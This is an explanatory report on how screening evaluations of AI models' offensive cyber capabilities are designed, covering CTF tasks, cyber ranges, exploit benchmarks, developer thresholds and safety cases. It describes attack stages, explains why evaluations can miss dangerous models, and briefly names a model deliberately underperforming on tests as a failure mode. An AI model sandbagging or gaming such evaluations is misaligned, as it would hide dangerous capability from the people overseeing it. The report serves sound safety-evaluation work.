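# Screening evaluations of AI models' offensive cyber capabilities: how they are designed and what their results show

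## What a screening evaluation is and why it is used

A screening evaluation is a test of an AI model that takes few resources to run and is usually automated. It helps evaluators decide whether they can rule out a given risk or must study the model more closely. Developers run such tests on their own models before release. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run them. One risk they screen for is that a model could carry out a cyberattack or help a person do so.

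A screening evaluation resembles medical screening, where a quick test given to many people identifies the few who should see a specialist. A thorough study of a single model can take security experts weeks, so evaluators cannot do one for every new model. A model passes the screening when it solves the tasks, so a pass is more worrying than a failure.

### Offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them, or carry out other parts of an attack. Many of these weaknesses are software flaws, which are mistakes that can let a program do something its owner did not intend. After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is a working way to use it. Getting from a flaw to an exploit can be difficult, because making a program run code of the attacker's choosing takes far more skill than making it crash. A zero-day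 is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

Besides using exploits, an intruder may have to gather information about the target, trick an employee into giving up a password, write malicious software, gain higher access rights and move from one machine to the next undetected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists tests for most of these skills in its report on managing cyber risk.

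Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because a flaw has to be found before it can be repaired. A high score is therefore not enough to establish that a model is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. The same model may help a novice a great deal but a state agency hardly at all. Developers' safety policies turn such judgements into capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires further study or safeguards.

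### How evaluators test a model as an agent

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To test whether it can attack a computer, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of its work. They give the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in an isolated test environment and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget, a cap on the text it may read and write in one attempt. A model working this way is called an agent. The scaffolds in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, also include error handling to help the model recover when something goes wrong.

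The usual task for such an agent is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. A computer can score the attempt by comparing that string with the right answer, so nobody has to read through it. Evaluators can also vary the difficulty widely. The narrow cyber tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) range from tasks suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to tasks that normally require ten or more years in the field.

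A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network in which an attack takes many connected steps. One AISI range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders, which makes the exercise easier than attacking a well-protected company.

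Running these evaluations costs little compared with expert labour. AISI estimated that one range run, limited to 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

### From cheap to costly assessment

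Automated tests of this kind are one part of a longer sequence of assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three types that developers use, in order of increasing cost and directness.

The evaluation that takes the least work compares a new model with earlier ones. Evaluators run the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, on the new model and on one they have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, they infer that it presents no greater risk. Similar scores can also be enough, provided the older model was safe because of specific safeguards and the new one will have them too. The work is mostly automated and takes days.

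Screening evaluations give indirect evidence because they infer real-world risk from test scores. This matters little when a model is far below any level of concern, since even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion. Closer to that level, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a real step towards a dangerous ability. Developers may therefore decide in advance that a set amount of improvement or elapsed time will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the danger still seems distant.

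In 2026, Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 by comparing it with its other models. It found Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which rank between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

The main advantage of a screening evaluation is speed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI a week later, before the planned release of the model's weights. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. The ranking is clear, but a rank below the frontier is less reassuring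 than it looks, because Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten attempts.

Where comparison cannot settle the matter, evaluators test for bottleneck skills. A bottleneck is an obstacle that, in the judgement of experts, keeps would-be attackers from causing severe harm. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model can do any of the following significantly better than the other resources an attacker could use:

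- plan an attack
- discover a new zero-day exploit
- develop complex malicious software
- gain higher access rights inside a system
- attack a well-protected target on its own

An attack requires a series of steps. If an attacker cannot complete one of them even with the model's help, the attack fails, so evaluators can call the risk low without testing the others.

This takes more expertise than a comparison. Specialists have to identify the obstacles, calibrate the difficulty against human experts' performance and draw out the best the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum puts the time needed at a few days to a couple of weeks after the evaluators receive the model, or longer if the first findings call for it. If the experts chose the wrong obstacle, a model that fails the test may still help an attacker in a way nobody examined. An attacker might also combine two models, each with abilities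 the other lacks.

Simulating a whole threat removes the need to assume that the experts chose the right obstacle. In some trials, evaluators stage a substantial part of an attack from beginning to end and observe how far the model gets. In others, they give the model to some participants and only ordinary tools to the rest; the difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. These simulations provide the most direct evidence available and can help estimate the size of a risk.

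It is also by far the most expensive, because such trials need control groups, enough participants for a reliable result and specialists who can judge whether the scenario is realistic. The Forum doubts that developers could run them for every model, and suggests using them periodically to gauge the general level of risk. Even in these trials, legal and safety constraints rule out a fully realistic attack, and the organisers remove some obstacles by telling participants what to aim for. A small trial can also miss a real effect.

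AISI organized its pilot scheme by the effort each level of testing required. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. A concerning or surprising result triggered one to two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability triggered several weeks of probing by experts, sometimes including trials with human participants. AISI left open how well the lighter tests predict the results of the heavier ones. It named false negatives, dangerous models that the lighter tests miss, as one way the prediction could fail. Such a scheme is most vulnerable to false negatives because only a notable result on the lighter tests triggers the heavier ones.

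In practice, developers run different types of evaluation in parallel or go back and forth between them rather than strictly following the sequence. The Forum also acknowledges that the line between a bottleneck test and a simulation is not always precise. The types differ less in cost in cyber than in biology, where a realistic trial may need a laboratory and trained supervisors. Once experts have built a cyber range, a model can attempt a long simulated attack for less than $100.

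### Why a screen is easy to pass

A screening test may flag a harmless model, in which case the evaluators spend days or weeks on a follow-up that finds nothing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because there may be no follow-up and the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum therefore acknowledges that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment.

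Evaluators can build that preference into the test by choosing tasks that are easier than the attack they worry about and giving the model help that a real attacker might lack. A model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to manage the real attack, while success shows only that the model can do something easier.

An evaluation can rule out a danger by showing that a model lacks the capability in question, or rule it in by showing that the model has it. An easy test can rule a danger out but is poor at ruling one in. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked researchers for tests that could rule risks in, where a strong enough score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It expected this to require harder and more relevant tasks, more comprehensive testing and close work with specialists.

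A hypothetical example shows how much more a failed screening test changes the estimated chance of danger than a passed one. Suppose evaluators give a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous before they test it. Their test catches 95% of dangerous models, meaning that those models pass it, but 40% of harmless models also pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Of the dangerous models, 95 would pass and 5 would fail. Of the harmless ones, 360 would pass and 540 would fail. So about 0.9% of the models that fail (5 of 545) would be dangerous, compared with about 21% of those that pass (95 of 455). A failure therefore cuts the chance of danger to less than a tenth of what it was, while a pass roughly doubles it but still leaves the model more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

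The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of danger after the result = odds before × (chance of that result from a dangerous model ÷ chance of that result from a harmless model)

The odds before the test are 1 to 9. For a failure, the ratio in brackets is 5% divided by 60%, or one twelfth, so the odds become 1 to 108. For a pass, the ratio is 95% divided by 40%, or about 2.4.

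How reassuring a failure is depends almost entirely on the catch rate. If the same test catches only 60% of dangerous models, 40 of the 100 dangerous models are among the 580 that fail. A model that fails then still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, not far below the 10% at the start. The catch rate could fall this low without any change to the tasks, because of a clumsy scaffold or because a model refuses to attempt tasks it could solve. AISI's open question about false negatives is a question about this catch rate.

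A harder test behaves differently again. Suppose that it too catches 60% of dangerous models, but that only 5% of harmless ones pass.

| Invented test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, run well | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Easy, run badly | 60% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% |

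The hard test is much better for confirming that a model is dangerous, but it is worse as a screen. Across 1,000 models, it leads to 315 fewer needless follow-ups than a well-run easy test but misses 35 more dangerous models, which is nine follow-ups saved for each additional miss. The easy test is therefore the better choice whenever missing one dangerous model is worse than doing nine needless follow-ups. At two weeks each, nine follow-ups take about four months of work, which is modest compared with the harm of releasing, without safeguards, a model capable of serious attacks.

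A screen can clear a model of dangerous cyber capabilities only if the model fails it, and by December 2026 the strongest models pass most of the older screens. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had solved nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, completed the institute's hardest range in every finished run. Weaker and open-weight models still fail often enough for such tests to distinguish between them, but the best open-weight models are improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three newer ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

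## Deciding what the test must rule out

A screening test can rule out only dangers that evaluators have defined beforehand. The claim that a model could help with cyberattacks is too vague to test, because the same is true of a search engine. A testable claim includes a person, a task and a standard of comparison. One example is that someone without security training, even with the model's help, cannot find flaws in a given set of programs as well as a junior security worker can.

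Evaluators usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack what, how, and with what harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting from the most severe outcomes, such as an attack that disables critical infrastructure, and learning from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. Specialists then write a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaws they use, the stages of the attack and the damage it does. Next they look for the bottlenecks where the model would help an attacker most, and test the model on those.

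### Developers' thresholds

A developer's capability threshold is a public, if general, statement of what its tests must rule out. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve developers that had published safety policies. The Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six of them as they stood in January 2026. In paraphrase, and without Microsoft's two lower levels, they were:

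| Developer | Level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI | Critical | Without human intervention, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
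| Anthropic | Single level (no longer in its policy) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
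| Meta | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |
| Microsoft | High | Give people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or enable well-resourced experts to attack well-protected targets in new ways |
| Amazon | Single level | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |

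Five of the six companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and a better guide to risk than the amount of computing used to train the model. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, which ties them more directly to harm but requires realistic scenarios that are hard to build.

Anthropic's entry is out of date. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. A separate framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet a legal requirement, covers cyberattacks and sorts capabilities into tiers. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), that framework treats novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as possible further criteria.

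OpenAI's two levels come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The company was still using the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

The Forum finds two common concerns behind the different wordings. One is that a model could enable people with little security training to carry out sophisticated attacks, which would increase the number of capable attackers. Microsoft's and Amazon's thresholds mainly address this concern. The other is that a model could carry out an entire attack by itself. Human operators get tired and can handle only so many targets, whereas an autonomous system could attack many at once, around the clock. OpenAI's levels and Meta's first two mainly address this second concern. Nearly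 every developer also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign in its own right.

An agent working alone on a task provides direct evidence about autonomous attacks but only indirect evidence about help to people, since a model that cannot finish a task may still help someone finish it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's High level, which is that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for that case because it treats automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, but a test built around automation alone would still miss it.

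Developers' thresholds also use undefined terms, such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help and "hardened" targets. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on how much help is significant or what counts as good protection, so two companies could obtain the same test scores and reach opposite conclusions. Most thresholds, though not Microsoft's Critical level, also leave out state agencies and other expert attackers, who could do the greatest harm.

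### From a feared harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps that connect a general concern to a particular test result. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear, aviation and railway engineers also write them. The template is for an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards. For a more capable model, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model reliably behaves well.

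The argument moves from a broad claim to claims specific enough to check. The developer can split a claim into parts, so that "the model poses no cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each kind of attack. This works only if the list of parts is complete. The developer can also replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to test, so that "the model is poor at finding flaws" becomes "the model fails these flaw-finding tasks". In that case, the test has to resemble the real activity. The developer has to state these assumptions and, where possible, defend them.

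Goemans and colleagues start with the objective that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They express this in words because they think nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable probability of harm. They then separate conventional attacks from novel ones. Experts can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the developer has to monitor use of the model after release, revise the safety case when something new appears and be able to take the model offline quickly. Even a perfect screening test would therefore support only part of the safety case.

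The second step is to choose threat models for the conventional attacks. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher.

Developers should test at least the "easiest" threat models, meaning those in which the least sophisticated abilities are enough to cause harm. They cannot list every possible attack, but they don't need to if attacks can be ranked by the ability they require, because a model that cannot help anyone with the least demanding harmful attack is unlikely to help anyone with a more demanding one. Failure on one fairly simple test can then stand in for failure on many difficult ones. Starting with the most demanding attacks would not work, because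 a model that failed to help a state agency break into a well-protected network might still help a novice break into a poorly protected one.

Passing an easy test is only weak evidence that a model can do harder tasks, so the developer then has to test harder scenarios or rely on safeguards. The ordering of skills from basic to advanced is also an assumption. A model may be poor at a skill that people find basic and good at one that they find advanced.

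Evaluators cannot let a model attack real infrastructure, so for the third step they need proxy tasks, which are testable tasks whose results should indicate a real-world ability. The example uses two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In the first set, a model might have to identify which file contains a flaw and then find the faulty code in that file.

Each set needs a pass mark, which should be based on human performance. Evaluators measure or estimate how well non-experts and apprentices would do with only an internet search. If non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 35%, a non-expert who solves 12% with the model's help has gained little. If the non-expert solves 40% with that help, they have done better than the apprentices, so the claim fails.

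In the fourth step, evaluators choose the setting in which to measure performance. A person can work with the model in conversation, or the model can work as an agent, with or without hints. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing agents even when the feared attacker is human, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

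The final step is the result that the model scored below the pass mark in the chosen setting. To rely on this result, the developer needs an independent check for errors and evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

### Where the argument can fail

A well-run test can still support a false conclusion, and Goemans and colleagues name several ways in which this could happen:

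- A novel attack does its damage before monitoring detects it.
- Commercial pressure deters the developer from withdrawing a dangerous model.
- Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's threat models omit them.
- Evaluators favour tasks that the model does badly on, because a failure clears it for release.
- Skills reinforce each other in a real attack, so separate scores understate what the model can do.
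- Attackers know better ways of improving the model's performance, or have better data with which to train it further.
- The model deliberately underperforms, which the authors thought very unlikely for the models of 2024.

Outside reviewers can check the choice of tasks, and working with national security agencies can help fill gaps in the threat models. Attackers may have better methods or data than the evaluators, so one proposal is to set thresholds cautiously enough that a model could perform somewhat better in the real world than in the test without yet being dangerous.

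How serious the first two problems are depends on how the developer releases the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a model runs on its developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. The safety case for an open-weight model has to anticipate more, because anyone may already have a copy and the developer can't withdraw it.

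The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions assign a probability to each claim and use these to work out how uncertain the conclusion is. Suppose an argument depends on five independent claims: that the threat models are the right ones, the tasks are realistic, the pass mark is correct, the evaluators drew out the model's full ability and the scoring is free of errors. If each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% each, it falls to 59%. If any claim is false, the argument no longer establishes that the model is harmless, although it may still be.

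### Starting from recorded attacks

Goemans and colleagues reason from a feared harm down to a test, which leaves the choice of threat model largely to expert opinion. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from what attackers had already tried. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases, from over 20 countries, in which someone had tried to use AI in a cyberattack. Using these and other records, they chose seven attack patterns that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

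- phishing, which tricks people into giving up information or access
- malware, or malicious software
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

They then looked for bottlenecks. In their view, the main danger of AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the resources an attack requires. Discovering a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months, and such demands have largely limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Speeding up a stage that is already easy changes little, but a model that makes a demanding stage easy could bring the whole attack within reach of many more people.

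Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final aim. To find the expensive phases, they used detailed records of past breaches from the security firm Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks.

They took 50 tasks that bore on these bottlenecks from the unpublished library of a company called Pattern Labs, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the tasks in training. The tasks covered finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50:

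| Difficulty | What the tasks require | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting common flaws in new settings | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Medium | Combining several steps | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Hard | Combining several insights, a challenge even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The overall rate of 22% reflects the mix of tasks as much as the model's ability. More than half of the tasks were of medium difficulty, and if each level had counted equally, the rate would have been 43%. The results by level are more informative because they show how sharply performance fell once a task required several steps. The model often made small errors in its commands, resorted to generic strategies or repeated minor variations of a failed attempt.

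Its success rate also varied by skill: 6% in exploiting flaws, 11% in gathering information, 30% in developing malware and 40% in tasks such as avoiding detection. This variation casts doubt on the idea of a single scale of difficulty. Evaluators who tested only how well the model exploited flaws, the skill that has received the most attention, would have missed what it did best.

Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That is plausible for a model of its time, though far stronger ones have since appeared. The researchers based this conclusion on their overall judgement rather than on a comparison with a pass mark. They also intended to measure how much time and money a model saves an attacker, but the main results they published for Gemini are success rates, which are a poor measure of those savings.

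Recorded attacks are also a weak starting point because they show only what people attempted with earlier models and what investigators noticed. A stronger model might enable attacks that nobody had thought worth trying. Goemans and colleagues leave attacks of this kind to monitoring after release.

### Setting an alarm below the threshold

A developer that acts only once a model has reached a dangerous level may act too late, because safeguards take time to build and a test may understate what the model can do. The developer can allow for this by setting an alarm at a lower level. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls this alarm a "yellow line", set before the "red line" of extreme risk. Models that cross the yellow line need stricter assurance than the basic testing required below it. Companies that define several levels, such as Microsoft, describe a similar arrangement in words.

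Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes numerical measures of two cyber risks. For the risk that a model helps human attackers, it uses Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. For the risk of autonomous attacks, it uses PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks based largely on known flaws. It converts the results into safety scores, where a higher score means a safer model. The Cybench score is 1 minus the share of tasks solved.

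A model triggers the alarm when its safety score falls below 0.6 on Cybench or 0.5 on PACEbench. That means solving more than 40% of the Cybench tasks (at least 17 of the 40) or earning more than half of the available points on PACEbench. No model in the 2025 tests did either. The best results were 25% on Cybench, by DeepSeek-R1, and 41.7% on PACEbench, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shanghai AI Lab says that it based the two alarm levels on its test results, and it offers them as a preliminary reference. Those results show how well the models of 2025 performed, but not the score at which a model becomes dangerous. The lab gives no number for the red line because it considers existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to set one, and it wants security experts to help decide. Without that number, nobody can say how wide the buffer between the alarm and the red line is, or whether there is one.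 Scores from people of known skill, as in the template of Goemans and colleagues, would at least show what level of human ability a score of 40% corresponds to.

A combined score can also hide which abilities a model has. The 2025 version of PACEbench gave 30% of the points for attacks on single flaws, 20% for attacks on groups of machines, 20% for a chained attack and 30% for getting past defences. A model that completed everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last two would score 0.5 and reach the alarm level, but so would a much more worrying model that completed everything in the last two and nothing in the first two.

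The meaning of a score also depends on the version of the test. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) enlarged PACEbench to 32 environments and gave more weight to groups of machines and chained attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the top score on the new version, 0.335, which was lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the earlier version. An alarm set at 0.5 is therefore harder to trigger on the new version.

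Chance also matters when a test has only 40 tasks. If these are treated as a random sample of similar tasks, a model that solves 10 of them has a true success rate between about 14% and 40%, at 95% confidence. The top of that range is the alarm level. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that it could not rule out that leading models had already crossed its yellow lines, and advised developers to strengthen safeguards on any model that came close.

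A buffer also has to cover the progress models make between evaluations. On a CTF test used by OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That rise of 49 percentage points in three months is more than three times the 15-point gap between the best Cybench result and the alarm, though the tasks may not be comparable to Cybench's.

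Such progress is hard to predict. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin defined by how much further the company might scale up its models. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, which avoided false precision but left the company to judge how far was enough.

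In December 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High level. This removes the need to choose an alarm score, but it means OpenAI may prepare for some models that turn out to be less capable.

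## Choosing the tasks

Once evaluators have decided which danger to rule out, they choose tasks to stand in for it. The cheapest are written questions, and the most expensive are attacks on real software and devices in a laboratory. Tasks that more closely resemble a real attack cost more to build and run, and their difficulty is harder to predict.

### Knowledge questions

A knowledge test consists of security questions, usually multiple-choice, and the score is the share of correct answers. Evaluators can run one without a scaffold or simulated network, and a computer can mark hundreds of answers in minutes.

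A model may do well on these tests because it knows about attacks, yet be unable to carry them out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a single accuracy figure, 84.8%, for both GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Astra does far better than Sol on practical exploit tasks. WMDP also covers subjects other than security, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how little a knowledge score can reveal about practical skill. A low score may help to clear a weak model, but a high score is mostly a reason to run a practical test.

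### Capture-the-flag tasks

Evaluators can assemble a set of CTF tasks with fairly little work by borrowing puzzles from competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They involve breaking codes, attacking websites, examining digital evidence, exploiting flaws and working out what a program does without its source code. The researchers added a script that solves each puzzle, so they knew that a model had not failed because the task was broken.

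Cybench grades each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original competition took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they allow a model's results to be compared with human performance. Of the eight models tested in 2024, the best four solved tasks that had taken the fastest team up to 11 minutes, and most attempts at these shorter tasks succeeded. No model solved a longer task without guidance, and the longest had a first solve time about 136 times as long as the hardest task a model solved.

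First solve time is still a rough measure. It records the fastest of many teams, so a typical professional would need longer, and it depends on who entered the competition and which puzzles they tried first. Difficulty can also differ between people and models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta coding model, notes that Cybench's difficulty labels do not always reflect how AI models perform. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used the share of human practitioners who solved each task, which ranged from 30% to 86% for its 17 basic tasks. Unlike first solve time, which shows how quickly the best people can apply a skill, this share shows how common the skill is.

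Small CTF sets cost even less to run, but their scores are less precise. Inspect Evals, an open library of ready-made tests, includes a version of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* with 11 tasks and a default limit of ten minutes each. The tasks include scanning a network, gaining higher access rights and defacing a website, but also a simple programming exercise. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on this version and 0.73 in the original paper. Inspect Evals attributes the gap to differences in prompts and in how the model communicates with the test, and warns against comparing the two scores. The 0.82 score has a standard error of 0.12, so chance alone could also explain the gap.

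CTF tasks leave out much of what an intruder has to do. Liu, Huang and colleagues object that the tasks carry a "presumption of guilt", because the target is known in advance to have a flaw. A real attacker first has to find a vulnerable machine among many sound ones. Most CTF tasks also test one skill at a time, on a small program, with nobody watching for intruders.

Cybench remained difficult for about a year. In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, the best model solved only a quarter of it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% in single attempts, so the test was saturated by then, and possibly earlier. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a co-founder of the security company Armadin says the company had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. However, Armadin's agents had extra training and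 human expertise, so its judgement does not show when models used as released saturated the benchmarks.

### Exploit development for known flaws

To test models on programs people use, evaluators choose flaws that researchers have already found and developers have fixed. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects. The model must write an input that triggers the flaw, which usually makes the program crash. Testing a range of models and agents took more than $40,000 of paid model use and 1,000 hours on high-end processors.

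A crash is only the start of an exploit, so *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers the flaw and asks it to run code it has no permission to run. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Building such a set takes considerable work. The researchers gathered 403 candidate flaws for the V8 tasks and kept only the 185 that passed their checks.

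Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), with standard defences switched off and two hours allowed per task. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for the whole set. That is expensive for a screening test, although evaluators could run a sample of the tasks for much less.

*ExploitGym* gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that nearly succeeds scores the same as one that never starts. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) instead divide the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. They tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws, with three runs per flaw. The table shows, for six of the models, how many flaws each took to a given stage in at least one run.

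| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited control inside V8 | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

All eight publicly available models would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test under these conditions. Scoring the steps shows that some came much closer to a working exploit than others, which is useful to a developer that wants a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The running cost also depends heavily on the model. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 for Mythos Preview and $100 for Haiku 4.5.

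These tests don't measure whether a model can find a flaw, because they give it a description of one. *ExploitBench* even supplies the developers' fix, which shows where the faulty code is. The tests also don't measure whether the model can do what an attacker would have to do next, which is to make the exploit work on machines whose exact setup is unknown, get it past security software and keep access afterwards. Lee and Brumley therefore warn against reading their scores as success rates for real attacks.

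### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests what an attacker does before and after using an exploit to get into a single machine. In *PACEbench*, some networks mix vulnerable machines with fully updated ones, so the model has to work out which to attack. In others, the model has to use one machine to reach the next, and in a third group a firewall protects the target. None of the seven models that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested in 2025 got past a firewall.

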